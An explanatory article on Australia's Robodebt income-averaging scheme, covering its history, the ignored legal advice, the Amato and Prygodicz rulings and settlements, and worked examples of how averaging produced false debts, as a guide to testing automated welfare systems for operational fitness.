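# Robodebt and how to test whether an automated welfare system is fit to operate

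## What Robodebt was, and what testing for operational fitness means

Robodebt, officially the Income Compliance Program, was an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used software to recover welfare payments. The software used a method called income averaging. It took the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office for a year or some other long period, divided it equally among the fortnights, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. If the averaged figure was higher than the income the person had declared at the time, the government asked for an explanation, and if the person gave no good explanation, it raised a debt. The method was unlawful and often gave the wrong answer. The government has since cancelled the debts, promised to refund the money it collected, and twice settled a class action over the scheme.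 Sums are in Australian dollars.

Three agencies were involved in Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (DHS), renamed Services Australia in 2019, designed and ran the scheme and paid benefits through its Centrelink service. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law that DHS applied. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) supplied the income data, known as PAYG data after the Pay As You Go tax system. For each job, the ATO held the employer's name, total income and a period of employment, but employers did not have to state that period more precisely than the financial year.

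Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks. A person with irregular hours might therefore be entitled to a different amount each time, as Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment on the first settlement. This was deliberate, because someone who earned nothing for two weeks needed help in those two weeks, whatever they earned in the rest of the year. A yearly total cannot show in which fortnights a person earned little. Many recipients do not work standard full-time hours, as Peter Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, and yearly totals suit students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

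### How DHS checked for overpayments before 2015

DHS and its predecessors had been matching their records against the tax office's since the 1990s, and against PAYG data since 2004. Staff examined about 20,000 of the highest-risk mismatches a year by hand, according to *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, Manthorpe's (2021) investigation as Commonwealth Ombudsman (the official who looks into complaints about federal agencies). Because a mismatch proved nothing by itself, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, could require the employer to provide pay details. Officers used averaging only as a last resort.

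In late 2014 DHS officials proposed to go through the unexamined mismatches. The royal commission into the scheme described what followed in the overview of its report, which appears in full in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The first target was 866,857 mismatches from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. At 20,000 a year, staff would have needed more than four decades to review them. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, approved further work on 20 February 2015, although DSS had advised that the law would have to change. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, and it went into the May budget as the main part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Later budget updates extended the scheme to income from as late as 2017–18.

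The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought the reasoning behind the savings was poor even on its own terms. A mismatch need not mean an overpayment, but officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts. Staff had already been picking out the 20,000 most likely and largest cases each year, and those had probably yielded most of the money.

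To reach the rest cheaply, DHS began treating the ATO's figure as enough to raise a debt, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. DHS mostly stopped using its powers to get pay records and left recipients to disprove the figure themselves, for jobs they might have held five years before. If they supplied nothing that DHS accepted as better evidence, the system applied averaging automatically. The whole exchange was meant to happen online because the savings depended on keeping staff out of it.

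### The versions of the scheme

The scheme changed its name and website several times but relied on averaging throughout. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for staff who answer customers' questions, lists a pilot and four versions. The dates and most of the counts below come from Manthorpe.

| Version | Start | What happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Early 2015 | Two-stage trial on debts from 2010–11 to 2012–13 | 2,600 people |
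| PAYG Manual Intervention Process | 1 July 2015 | Staff carried out by hand the steps planned for the software | About 100,000 mismatches |
| Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) | 1 July 2016, in full from September 2016 | Software and a website replaced most of the staff work | 1,000 cases at first, then about 20,000 letters a week |
| Employment Income Confirmation (EIC) | February 2017 | A website that was easier to use | With CUPI, very roughly 330,000 averaged debts |
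| Check and Update Past Income (CUPI) | October 2018 | A new website, which outlived averaging and was still running in April 2021 | See EIC |

Under the OCI, a case began with a letter about the mismatch. The recipient was supposed to go online and confirm or correct the ATO's figure. If they didn't respond, DHS averaged their income. Honestly confirming the figure very often had the same result, because DHS didn't warn people that it would spread the annual sum they had confirmed across every fortnight. DHS then issued a debt notice, sometimes with a 10 per cent penalty. It collected debts by deducting money from current benefits, taking tax refunds and using debt collectors. By 27 January 2017, according to DHS's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the OCI.

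The royal commission's overview has no separate count for EIC or CUPI, so the estimate in the table comes from subtraction. Services Australia told Manthorpe in August 2020 that it had found 525,648 averaged debts, about 70 per cent of all debts raised under the program. Staff found about 97,000 of these only after widening their search to include debts from before the website opened and cases the first search had missed. Subtracting those 97,000 and the 99,404 people from the OCI leaves about 330,000. This figure is rough because it mixes people with debts, and because some reviews opened under the OCI must have closed after January 2017. But only a very large error would change the conclusion that most of the averaged debts date from after the scheme's faults had become national news.

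### The pause, the restart and the end

Those faults became news within about three months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, the Australian press and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, many of whom had first heard of the debt from a collector, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. DHS paused the OCI in January 2017 to make improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

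It is not quite clear how long the pause lasted. The anti-corruption body places the restart after April 2017, when the Ombudsman published a report that raised no objection to the scheme's legality. Manthorpe dates the release of the EIC website to February. Both may be right if DHS introduced the new website in stages. In either case, averaging resumed with the new website and continued for more than two and a half years.

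On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based only on averaged ATO income. Eight days later, in the test case *Amato*, it consented to a Federal Court declaration that such a debt was invalid, because an averaged figure could not by itself show that the person owed anything.

### Refunds, settlements and inquiries

The government announced on 29 May 2020 that it would refund what people had paid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It soon added that it would cancel the unpaid debts. Refunds began in July 2020, and by November most people had received their refund or had their debt cancelled.

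The law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action on the day of the November 2019 announcement. The parties settled on the first morning of the trial, 16 November 2020, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the terms on 11 June 2021. The Commonwealth would pay $112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. This was in effect interest on money it had held unlawfully. Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He wrote that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation, and he saw little in the evidence to show that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

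In August 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivered its report on 7 July 2023 with 57 recommendations, and its hearings made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class asked for leave to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that they could argue misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong which requires that an official knew, or did not care, that an act was unlawful and would cause harm. (The anti-corruption commission has since found that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct.) The government went to mediation in July 2025 and agreed to pay again.

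The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth will pay up to $548.5 million: $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million to administer the payments and $13.5 million in legal costs (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). People who received the earlier $112 million keep it. Someone who repaid an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750 without evidence. Someone who was pursued but paid nothing can take $1,000 if they show some loss. Either can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. About 125,000 claimants have registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), and the last payments are due by the end of July 2028.

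### Which figures to use

Accounts of Robodebt contain a confusing number of totals. Most of them are compatible once it is clear what each one counts.

According to both judges, the Commonwealth asserted unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and recovered money from about 381,000 of them. The other 52,000 or so had an averaged debt but paid nothing. The class action covered more people, about 648,000, because it included everyone who had received a mismatch letter and then a demand for repayment. About 202,000 of them got nothing from the 2021 settlement, mostly because their final debts were based on payslips or bank statements rather than averaging. Some of those 202,000 had started with an averaged debt, which DHS recalculated after they sent in their records. The arithmetic suggests that the 433,000 figure excludes these people, and if so, it is a minimum for the number who ever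 received an averaged debt.

The number of debts exceeds the number of people because one person could have several debts. The government first estimated, in May 2020, that there were 470,000 averaged debts. A later and better estimate is 525,648. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims", a figure that may come from this later count of debts and does not match any of the courts' counts of people.

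The royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times puts the debts written off at $1.751 billion and the refunds at $746 million. The judges give at least $1.763 billion and about $751 million. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, gives $1.73 billion and almost $752 million. These are counts of the same debts and refunds, probably made at different dates, and they differ by less than 2 per cent. The courts' figures are preferable because Beach was still using them in 2026. Adding the two sums would count the refunds twice, because DHS collected $751 million of the $1.763 billion it demanded and never collected the other billion or so.

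This also explains the cost of "more than $2.4 billion" that The New Daily reported, which is almost exactly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. That total includes cancelled debts that nobody had paid, which are not money spent. The refunds and the two settlements together come to about $1.4 billion, and more than half of that was the recipients' own money returned to them.

The last confusing figure is "20,000 a week", which must count letters that opened a review, not new debts. The Australian Senate's committee website calls them "debt notifications", but the royal commission wrote only of "notifications". If each had been a debt, there would have been 260,000 debts in the thirteen weeks from the end of September to the end of December 2016. But only about 131,000 people had been through the OCI by late January, since the 99,404 people with averaged debts were 76 per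 cent of the total. Even so, DHS was now opening as many reviews in a week as its staff used to do in a year.

### What kind of system it was, and what fitness means

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles a decision about a person, whether or not it is called AI. Some of these systems are rule-based: people write out the steps, and the same input always gives the same result. Others use a learned model, whose behaviour comes from past data. For instance, developers might fit a model to thousands of old cases in which investigators did or did not find fraud, then use it to score new ones. The language models behind chatbots are also learned models. Robodebt was a rule-based system. Its steps were to fetch the ATO figure, divide it by the number of fortnights, compare, send a letter, wait and raise a debt. Officials had chosen all of these steps, and none of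 them was learned from data.

Either kind of system can be tested for operational fitness. A system is fit to operate if, with the data, staff and people involved in its actual use, its decisions are lawful and accurate and its errors are found and undone. Showing this takes more than a legal opinion or a software test.

If Parliament had passed a law in 2015 allowing averaging, the debts would have been legal, but DHS would still have been writing to former recipients at addresses they had left years before. Its pilots had already shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The OCI would still have deleted details of income that people had declared, and counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Some people whose debts were invalid had been overpaid, as the Commonwealth argued in court. Nobody has established how many of the 525,648 unlawful debts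 were also false, meaning that they were raised against people who owed nothing or owed less than the amount claimed.

Accuracy in a laboratory is also different from operational fitness. A tester with clean data could have confirmed that the software divided correctly and applied its rules as written. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion, that the OCI raised accurate debts "based on the available information". For anyone who had not answered the letter, that information was total income for a year or a job. Checking whether a debt was right meant comparing it with ground truth, the best evidence of the correct answer, which in this case was payslips for the fortnights in question.

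Testing for operational fitness also includes checking whether errors can be undone. When the government gave up averaging in November 2019, Services Australia could not list the affected debts because its system had never recorded which ones used the method. Staff had to open the files one at a time and look for runs of identical earnings. According to Manthorpe, they had substantially finished by May 2020, and the agency kept collecting each debt until they reached it.

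## Checking that the law allows the decision and the method

An agency can make the first check before anyone writes code, and the work falls mostly to lawyers. It goes like this:

1. List every step the software will take, and beside each one write the legal provision that permits it. If nobody can name a provision, the step comes out or Parliament changes the law.
2. Mark the steps where the law leaves something to an official's judgement, such as whether a person had a good reason for missing a deadline. A fixed rule can't exercise judgement, so these steps need a person or a change in the law.
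3. For each fact the software will decide, write down what evidence the law requires and what evidence the software will actually have.
4. Give the whole list to a lawyer who had no part in designing the system, and get a signed, final opinion before launch.

In *Automated decision-making* (2024), the lawyers Nicola Johnson and Michelle Harradine similarly recommend that lawyers, policy staff, operational staff and programmers design these systems together, and that agencies keep testing whether the code matches the law. They also suggest checking that the machine makes the same decisions as people on the same data. Robodebt would have passed that last test, because in 2015 DHS staff were averaging by hand under the same instructions.

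The table applies the list to Robodebt.

| Step | What the law had to allow | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get a person's income from the ATO | Agencies exchanging tax records | A question of privacy and secrecy law, which settles nothing about the later steps |
| Spread the income equally over fortnights | An average standing in for actual fortnightly income | Only in circumstances listed in the Act, or with evidence that the income was steady |
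| Raise a debt if the person doesn't reply | A finding of debt without further evidence | No |
| Do this without an official | A computer making the decision | Yes |
| Add a penalty and take a tax refund | Both, on top of a valid debt | No, because there was no valid debt |

### The legal advice from 2014 to 2019

DHS began by misreading the law. In June 2014, officials in its compliance branch, who were not lawyers, proposed calculating debts from averaged PAYG income. They said that "legislation itself is not a barrier" because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. That section allows a form of averaging in circumstances it specifies. The royal commission called the branch's reading a complete misunderstanding, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

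They also argued that averaging satisfied the requirement to use fortnightly income because it produces a fortnightly amount. This confuses an average per fortnight with the amount a person earned in a given fortnight. Their other argument was that DHS had always averaged income. DHS had done so before, but "relatively seldom", according to the royal commission, as quoted in the Law Society Journal. Usually the recipient had agreed and staff had other information suggesting that the result was reliable.

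DSS saw the problem quickly. In late 2014 it asked its in-house lawyers whether the method was "legally defensible", as Information Age reported. They replied that a debt calculated by "smoothing" income over a year or another period "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DSS's policy staff agreed, and warned that the amount of the debt might also be wrong. In January 2015 a DSS official again advised strongly against the proposal. The deputy secretary who received this advice later accepted that it was unequivocal. DHS officials drafted a reply, but admitted to the royal commission that it did not sensibly answer the legal objection.

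The design of the check should take account of what happened to this advice on its way to Cabinet. An extract in *Justice for Robodebt* shows that the brief Scott Morrison signed in February 2015 mentioned DSS's view that the scheme would need new legislation. But DHS had already removed the references to averaging from the description of the scheme, so a reader could not easily tell why DSS held that view. Within two weeks of Morrison signing the brief, the draft Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. The final version said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

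The scheme therefore started even though nobody had answered a written legal objection to it. DSS obtained a more favourable opinion, also from an in-house lawyer, only in early 2017, when the press was attacking the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the royal commission found that this opinion was wrong and that the lawyer had written it under pressure.

DHS said publicly at the time that it used averaging only as a "last resort". That wasn't true in any ordinary sense, since DHS had mostly stopped asking employers for pay records. It would have been a poor argument even if true, because a yearly total isn't evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even when an agency has nothing else to use. At a hearing described in InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023), Holmes told a departmental witness that the legal case for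 averaging was "really unconvincing". The witness conceded that it would have been prudent to get outside advice.

By then the government had two conflicting in-house opinions, which was a strong reason to seek an outside one. DSS eventually asked the law firm Clayton Utz, which supplied a draft in 2018. InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear, just forget* (2022) reports that the firm offered to "rework subtly" what it had written but warned that there was little room to do so. This strongly suggests that the draft was unfavourable. DSS paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. A DSS lawyer told the royal commission that the department ordinarily received outside advice in draft, reviewed it and then decided what to do with it. One official, Kristin Lumley, had warned a colleague by email that the matter would "definitely end up in the Federal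 Court", as The New Daily (2023) reported.

Meanwhile the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) was ruling against the method. The AAT conducted merits review, meaning that its members considered each case afresh and made a new decision. By 30 May 2017 it had rejected averaging from ATO data in about 29 cases, according to Murphy. A tribunal ruling settles only the case in front of it, so DHS could accept each loss and go on averaging everyone else's income. Murphy thought the Commonwealth should have either heeded the rulings or appealed them to a court, which could have settled the question for good. This suggests adding a rule to the procedure above: a ruling against the method, rather than on the facts of one person's case, should reopen the legal check for the whole system.

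DHS treated advice about a court case in the same narrow way. A recipient named Masterton had challenged her debt in the Federal Court before Amato did, and government lawyers advised that the debt had no statutory basis. A DHS official eventually accepted at the royal commission that the advice clearly implied the wider scheme had no statutory basis either, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). He said his role had been to deliver government policy.

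The government finally asked the Solicitor-General, its most senior barrister, who advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The scheme ended about two months later. The head of the responsible department testified that the minister, Stuart Robert, dismissed the advice, but Robert denies this in InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023). He also testified that until the advice arrived he had kept defending the scheme in public, whatever his personal opinion, because he saw that as a cabinet minister's duty. That may be how cabinets work, but it lets a system keep issuing demands for as long as its owners avoid asking whether it is lawful. An agency therefore needs a rule to stop raising debts while serious legal doubt remains.

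### Changes to how government handles legal advice

Several of the royal commission's recommendations address these failures directly. Four concern new policy proposals, the documents in which ministers ask Cabinet for money:

- Each proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law to be carried out lawfully, separately from any law needed to authorise the spending (15.1).
- Any legal advice on that point should go with the proposal to other agencies and ministers (15.2).
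- The proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law practice, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it (15.3).
- The standard checklist should make plain who advised on what legal risk (15.4).

The government accepted all of these except 15.2, which it accepted only "in principle". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) says that short summaries would serve ministers better than whole legal opinions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since reported that the budget recommendations have been implemented.

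The exception is unfortunate. A statement under 15.1 would not have stopped Robodebt by itself, because the 2015 proposal contained a false statement about legislation. Attaching the 2014 advice would have exposed it. A summary is much weaker protection, since officials reduced that advice to a line in the minister's brief, and the Cabinet papers later left it out. The requirement about the Australian Government Solicitor partly makes up for this, because an agency would now have to lie about a specific, easily checked fact or admit that nobody independent had agreed with its advice.

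Under recommendations 19.5 and 19.6, DSS or Services Australia should, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, either have it finalised or record its decision not to, with reasons. The government accepted both recommendations at least in principle, as it did all the others. Under such a rule, someone could still have shelved the Clayton Utz draft in 2018, but they would have had to record their reasons. When an automated system is about to launch, it would be safer to treat draft advice as no advice at all.

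### What the court declared in *Amato*

Deanna Amato's case shows what was wrong with the evidence. DHS took her income for the 2012 financial year, divided it among 26 fortnights, and raised a debt of $2,754, including a penalty. DHS had been writing to an old address, so she didn't know about the debt until the government seized her tax refund (Victoria Legal Aid, *Explainer*, 2019).

Under sections 1222A and 1223 of the Social Security Act, a debt could arise only if a person had received a benefit they were not entitled to. Entitlement was calculated fortnightly, so the decision-maker had to be satisfied that in particular fortnights Amato had earned a specific amount more than she had declared. The decision-maker had only a yearly total and an assumption that she had earned it evenly.

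Justice Davies's orders of 27 November 2019 state that there was "no probative material" to support that assumption, The Canberra Times reported. Probative material is evidence that makes a fact more or less likely. Someone who earned $13,000 in a year might have earned $500 in every fortnight, or $1,000 in half of them and nothing in the rest. In the second case, they could have claimed benefits only in the fortnights without work and truthfully declared zero income each time. Because the annual total is the same in both cases, the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that Amato owed a debt of that amount, and the demand was invalid. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful.

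The orders also affect who must prove a debt. DHS had left recipients to disprove the debts it claimed. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, describes this as a reversal of the onus of proof, the burden of establishing a fact. An agency may lawfully ask people for information, but a person's failure to answer a letter does not show what they earned five years earlier. They may have moved house, as Amato had. The agency still needs its own evidence before it claims a debt.

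Amato's lawyers made two further arguments, outlined in the submissions that Victoria Legal Aid published. DHS had a legal power to obtain information, and the Act contained specific provisions on when officials could apportion income over time. Both points count against the government, because DHS had little excuse for guessing when it could demand payslips, and Parliament evidently specified when it wanted to let officials apportion income.

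### What *Prygodicz* added

*Amato* ended without a trial at which the government defended averaging. Instead, the judge made consent orders in wording the parties had agreed on. The orders concerned one woman's debt so, strictly speaking, hundreds of thousands of other people still had no ruling in their favour.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* extended the result to the whole class action in June 2021. Under the court's declaration, a decision that someone owed a debt was invalid if four things were true:

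- the person's benefit depended on their fortnightly income;
- the Commonwealth assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported;
- it arrived at that assumption by averaging ATO data over a longer period;
- it relied solely on that data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount, and nothing else to support the assumption.

The last condition is the most useful for system designers because it shows where the legal boundary lies. The law allowed averaging if other evidence showed that the average was representative, such as a full-time worker on a fixed salary confirming that their pay had not changed. A lawful version of Robodebt could have checked for such evidence and stopped when it found none. It would have raised far fewer debts, and probably would not have produced the savings that were the reason for the scheme.

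This declaration was also part of a settlement. The Commonwealth had stopped contesting the point in February 2020 and formally admitted it that July, so Murphy did not have to decide between competing arguments. Beach replaced the settlement in 2026 but left the declaration in place, and he too relied on the Commonwealth's "own confession" that it lacked a legal basis.

The government never fought the question in court, but that probably doesn't affect the main conclusion. DSS's lawyers in 2014, the tribunal in about 29 cases and the Solicitor-General all reached much the same view, and the only known contrary opinion is the discredited 2017 advice. The lack of a contested ruling matters more in borderline cases, because no judge has had to decide how much evidence of steady income is enough, for instance whether an employer's letter would do, or a pattern of equal payments in the months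 on either side. A team that wanted to use averaging lawfully would need advice on that.

### Permission to use a computer and permission to use a method

The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows a computer to make decisions under the control of the department's secretary. But the debt still had to arise under social security law, as BTW Media points out. The power to use a computer does not change what counts as a debt or what evidence proves one, so it was not enough to make Robodebt lawful.

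One can test for this confusion by imagining a clerk doing everything the software would do. If the clerk would be acting unlawfully, the automated process is unlawful too, and no provision about computers can make it lawful. During Robodebt's manual phase, staff raised debts by averaging, and those debts were just as invalid as the ones the software raised later. Conversely, a calculation may be lawful when an official does it, but the law may allow only an official to make the decision.

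Permission to obtain the data is also a separate matter. After the royal commission, the ATO and Services Australia got external legal advice confirming that their exchanges of income data comply with privacy, secrecy and tax file number rules. The advice was worth getting, but an agency could have had the same advice in 2015, followed it scrupulously, and still run Robodebt, because the scheme's main legal fault was in what DHS inferred from the data.

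### Income apportionment

Services Australia had another calculation, called income apportionment, which had a similar fault and lasted much longer. When a payslip's dates did not match a recipient's benefit fortnight, staff spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered, then counted the days falling in each benefit fortnight.

Suppose a payslip covers the 1st to the 14th of a month and shows $600, and a new benefit fortnight starts on the 8th. Apportionment assigns $300 to each benefit fortnight. If the person worked all their shifts in the first week, the earlier fortnight should show $600 and the later one nothing. Someone who correctly declared no income for the later fortnight now appears to have failed to declare $300. The two errors may not cancel out. Recipients can earn a certain amount each fortnight before their benefit falls, so moving income from one fortnight to another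 can change the total they are owed.

This assumption was much milder than Robodebt's. It started from real payslips and misplaced income by days, whereas averaging could misplace it by months. But before December 2020 the law counted wages in the fortnight they were earned, and a payslip that covers parts of two fortnights does not show how much was earned in each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2023 that the agency had been apportioning income unlawfully since at least 2003. In 2024 the AAT held in *FTXB* that the method was unlawful.

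In 2025 Parliament passed a law that made apportionment valid retrospectively, which it had never done for averaging. Under the law, old debts would not fail merely because staff had used the method, and some of the people affected could receive payments. This was arguably defensible, given how old many of the records were and how hard it would be to reconstruct individual shifts. But the law fixed only the legal problem, and apportionment still puts the $300 in the example in the wrong fortnight.

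Apportionment is in some ways a more worrying precedent than Robodebt for an agency checking its systems. Robodebt had a written objection on file from the start, whereas apportionment seems to have been a routine step that staff applied in good faith for years. The way to find such a mistake is to check which section of the Act permits each line of the calculation, including the lines everyone regards as settled practice.

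### Automated decisions and discretion

Australia now has official guidance on some of this for people who prepare new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, updated its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) in March. The note gives drafting advice and is expressly not government policy or a full statement of the law.

The drafters define automated decision making to include systems that make a decision, recommend one, summarise a case for an official or help to establish facts, for example by data matching. They write that a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. The provision must set out which decisions the system may make and name the holder of a particular office, such as the department's secretary, as ultimately responsible. The law usually treats the system's decision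 as that person's own.

They then distinguish decisions based on objective criteria from those that involve judgement. Whether someone has turned 67 is an objective question. Their examples of judgement include whether a person made reasonable efforts, whether they are fit and proper to hold a licence, and whether an action is in the public interest. An agency that wants to automate a decision involving judgement should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees will ask whether the system might "fetter" a discretion, which means applying a fixed rule to people whose cases the law requires someone to consider individually. The system for penalising jobseekers later had this problem.

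Robodebt is hard to classify under that scheme. Someone had to judge whether dividing by 26 gave good enough evidence of what a person had earned, but an official filling in a form might well have classed the calculation as objective. Anyone using the guidance should therefore look for hidden judgements about evidence as well as the obvious ones about reasonableness or the public interest.

More basically, the guidance applies only when an agency asks the drafters for new legislation. DHS never did, because its proposal to Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed.

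## Checking that the calculation gives the right answer

The tester next checks the arithmetic by taking a case where the person's earnings in each fortnight are already known, working out what they owed, and comparing that amount with the software's result. Testing averaging this way would have measured, in dollars, the problem the lawyers objected to.

### The averaging algorithm

Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed in Deanna Amato's test case, sets out the calculation in the EIC version of the scheme:

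1. Compare the ATO's total for the year with the total the person declared to Centrelink. If the person was on benefit for only part of the year, say a quarter, first reduce the ATO's total to a quarter. A large enough gap starts a review.
2. For each job, divide the total pay by the number of days in the period of employment and multiply by 14. The result is the averaged fortnightly income.
3. Enter that figure in every benefit fortnight within the period of employment, in place of what the person declared. Keep the declared figure only if DHS had already verified it, for instance against payslips.
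4. Work out the benefit again for each of those fortnights. Where the person received more than the new figure allows, count the difference as an overpayment.
5. Add up the overpayments. If they come to more than $50, and neither the file nor the person explains them, raise a debt. Add 10 per cent if the person supplied no information.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), written when Glenn was acting Ombudsman, describes how the earlier OCI version handled incomplete pay figures. If a person supplied figures for only some fortnights, the software spread the remaining pay over the other fortnights.

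The mistake is in step 1. If someone spent a quarter of the year on benefit, this step assigns a quarter of their annual pay to that period, which assumes that they earned it evenly over the year. People who had earned all their money while off benefit therefore appeared to have under-reported their income even before it was averaged across fortnights.

Step 2 depends heavily on the dates the employer reports. The averaging period was often whatever period the employer had indicated, according to the royal commission's report as quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), and an employer could give the whole financial year. Glenn's example is a student who works for two weeks in each holiday. The employer may report a single job running from the first day to the last, and the software then spreads a few weeks' pay over months when the student did no work.

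Ms H, one of the people in Glenn's report, left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit. The ATO's data showed the job lasting all of 2010–11, so the software averaged her pay across the year, and she received a debt notice for $5,874.53. Staff eventually reduced the debt to zero. Centrelink already had the right date, because it had confirmed with the employer in December 2010 that she stopped work on 26 November.

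### A false debt, worked through

The rules for Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, show how large such errors could be. In July 2016 a single person without children could receive up to $527.60 a fortnight, according to Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*. The first $104 of fortnightly income made no difference. Each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 reduced it by 60 cents. At $1,023 the benefit stopped. (The examples below leave out Working Credit, which let people with little income build up credits and later earn more before losing benefit. They also treat a year as exactly 26 fortnights.)

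Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights at $1,600 a fortnight and claims nothing. The job ends, and she spends the next 13 fortnights on Newstart with no income, which she reports truthfully. She owes nothing. But her employer has given the whole year as the period of employment, so the calculation runs as follows:

- Total pay is $1,600 × 13 = $20,800, and $20,800 ÷ 26 = $800 a fortnight.
- On $800 she would lose 50 cents on each of the $150 between $104 and $254, which is $75.00.
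- She would also lose 60 cents on each of the $546 above $254, which is $327.60.
- The supposed overpayment is $402.60 a fortnight, and over 13 fortnights it comes to $5,233.80.

DHS would be asking her to repay about three-quarters of the $6,858.80 in benefits it had paid her in those 13 fortnights, before any penalty. If the employer had given the true end date, the software would have put $1,600 into each of the other 13 fortnights, when she was working. She received no benefit in those fortnights, so the debt would have been zero.

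Amato's case followed this pattern. She told the royal commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the year and then stopped to study. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, quotes her evidence in an article on the Austaxpolicy website. DHS first claimed $2,924.28, not counting the penalty, which was more than the $2,882.20 in student benefit it had paid her. The claim could exceed the benefit because the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received no benefit. Software could easily have rejected any debt larger than the benefit it was meant to recover.

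After Amato sued, DHS got records from her employer and her bank. They showed that DHS had overpaid her once, by $1.48, and had underpaid her by $486.64. Nearly all of the underpayment was for the fortnight that DHS had wrongly included in her debt.

### When averaging makes a debt too small

Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Suppose a person is on Newstart all year and alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and $400 the next. Under the law, their payment falls by nothing in the first fortnight and by $162.60 in the second, an average of $81.30. Averaging puts their income at $200 every fortnight, which reduces each payment by only $48. If they had declared none of these earnings, they would owe $2,113.80 for the year, but DHS would ask for $1,248.

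The errors go in opposite directions because the amount of benefit lost per dollar earned varies with income. In the first example, averaging moves income from fortnights in which the woman had no benefit to lose to fortnights in which she did. In the second, it takes income out of a fortnight in which each dollar reduced the benefit by 50 or 60 cents and puts much of it into a fortnight in which it doesn't reduce the benefit at all.

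Averaging causes no error when income is steady, because the average equals what the person earned each fortnight. It also causes no error when income varies within a single band. Someone who alternates between $300 and $500 a fortnight stays in the 60-cent band, so their payments over the year are reduced by the same total as if they had earned $400 every fortnight.

The two errors mostly affected different people, so they shouldn't be treated as balancing out across the scheme. For people who had told the truth, the errors were almost entirely to their disadvantage. A recipient who was on benefit all year and declared everything had the same yearly total at Centrelink as at the ATO, so step 1 would normally pass over them. The people who gained from an understated debt were therefore mostly those who had failed to declare something. The woman in the first example declared everything correctly,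 but step 1 still selected her because half of $20,800 is $10,400 and she had declared zero.

### How much recipients' earnings varied

How often averaging gives the wrong answer depends on how many recipients have uneven earnings. The royal commission asked Whiteford whether the assumption of steady income could be regarded as reasonably accurate, one of the questions listed in the record of his *report to the royal commission into the robodebt scheme*.

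He answered it with DSS's own data for 2010–11 to 2018–19. The data covered five types of payment, whose recipients made up about 91 per cent of the people reviewed between 2016 and 2019. As he reports on Austaxpolicy, very few of those with earnings had a stable income over a financial year:

| Payment | Share of earners with stable income |
|---|---|
| Youth payments | Less than 3 per cent |
| Newstart and Austudy | Around 5 per cent |
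| Parenting payments | 5 to 10 per cent |

Incomes also varied by large amounts. Among most of those with variable income, more than 90 per cent had periods when they earned over $100 a fortnight more or less than their average, and more than 80 per cent had periods when the difference was over $200.

These figures don't mean that 95 per cent of averaged debts were wrong, because a single unusual fortnight is apparently enough to put someone in the variable group, and averaging still gives the right result when income varies within one band of the income test. But the free area and the 50-cent band together cover only $254, so a $200 swing will usually move someone with modest earnings from one band into another.

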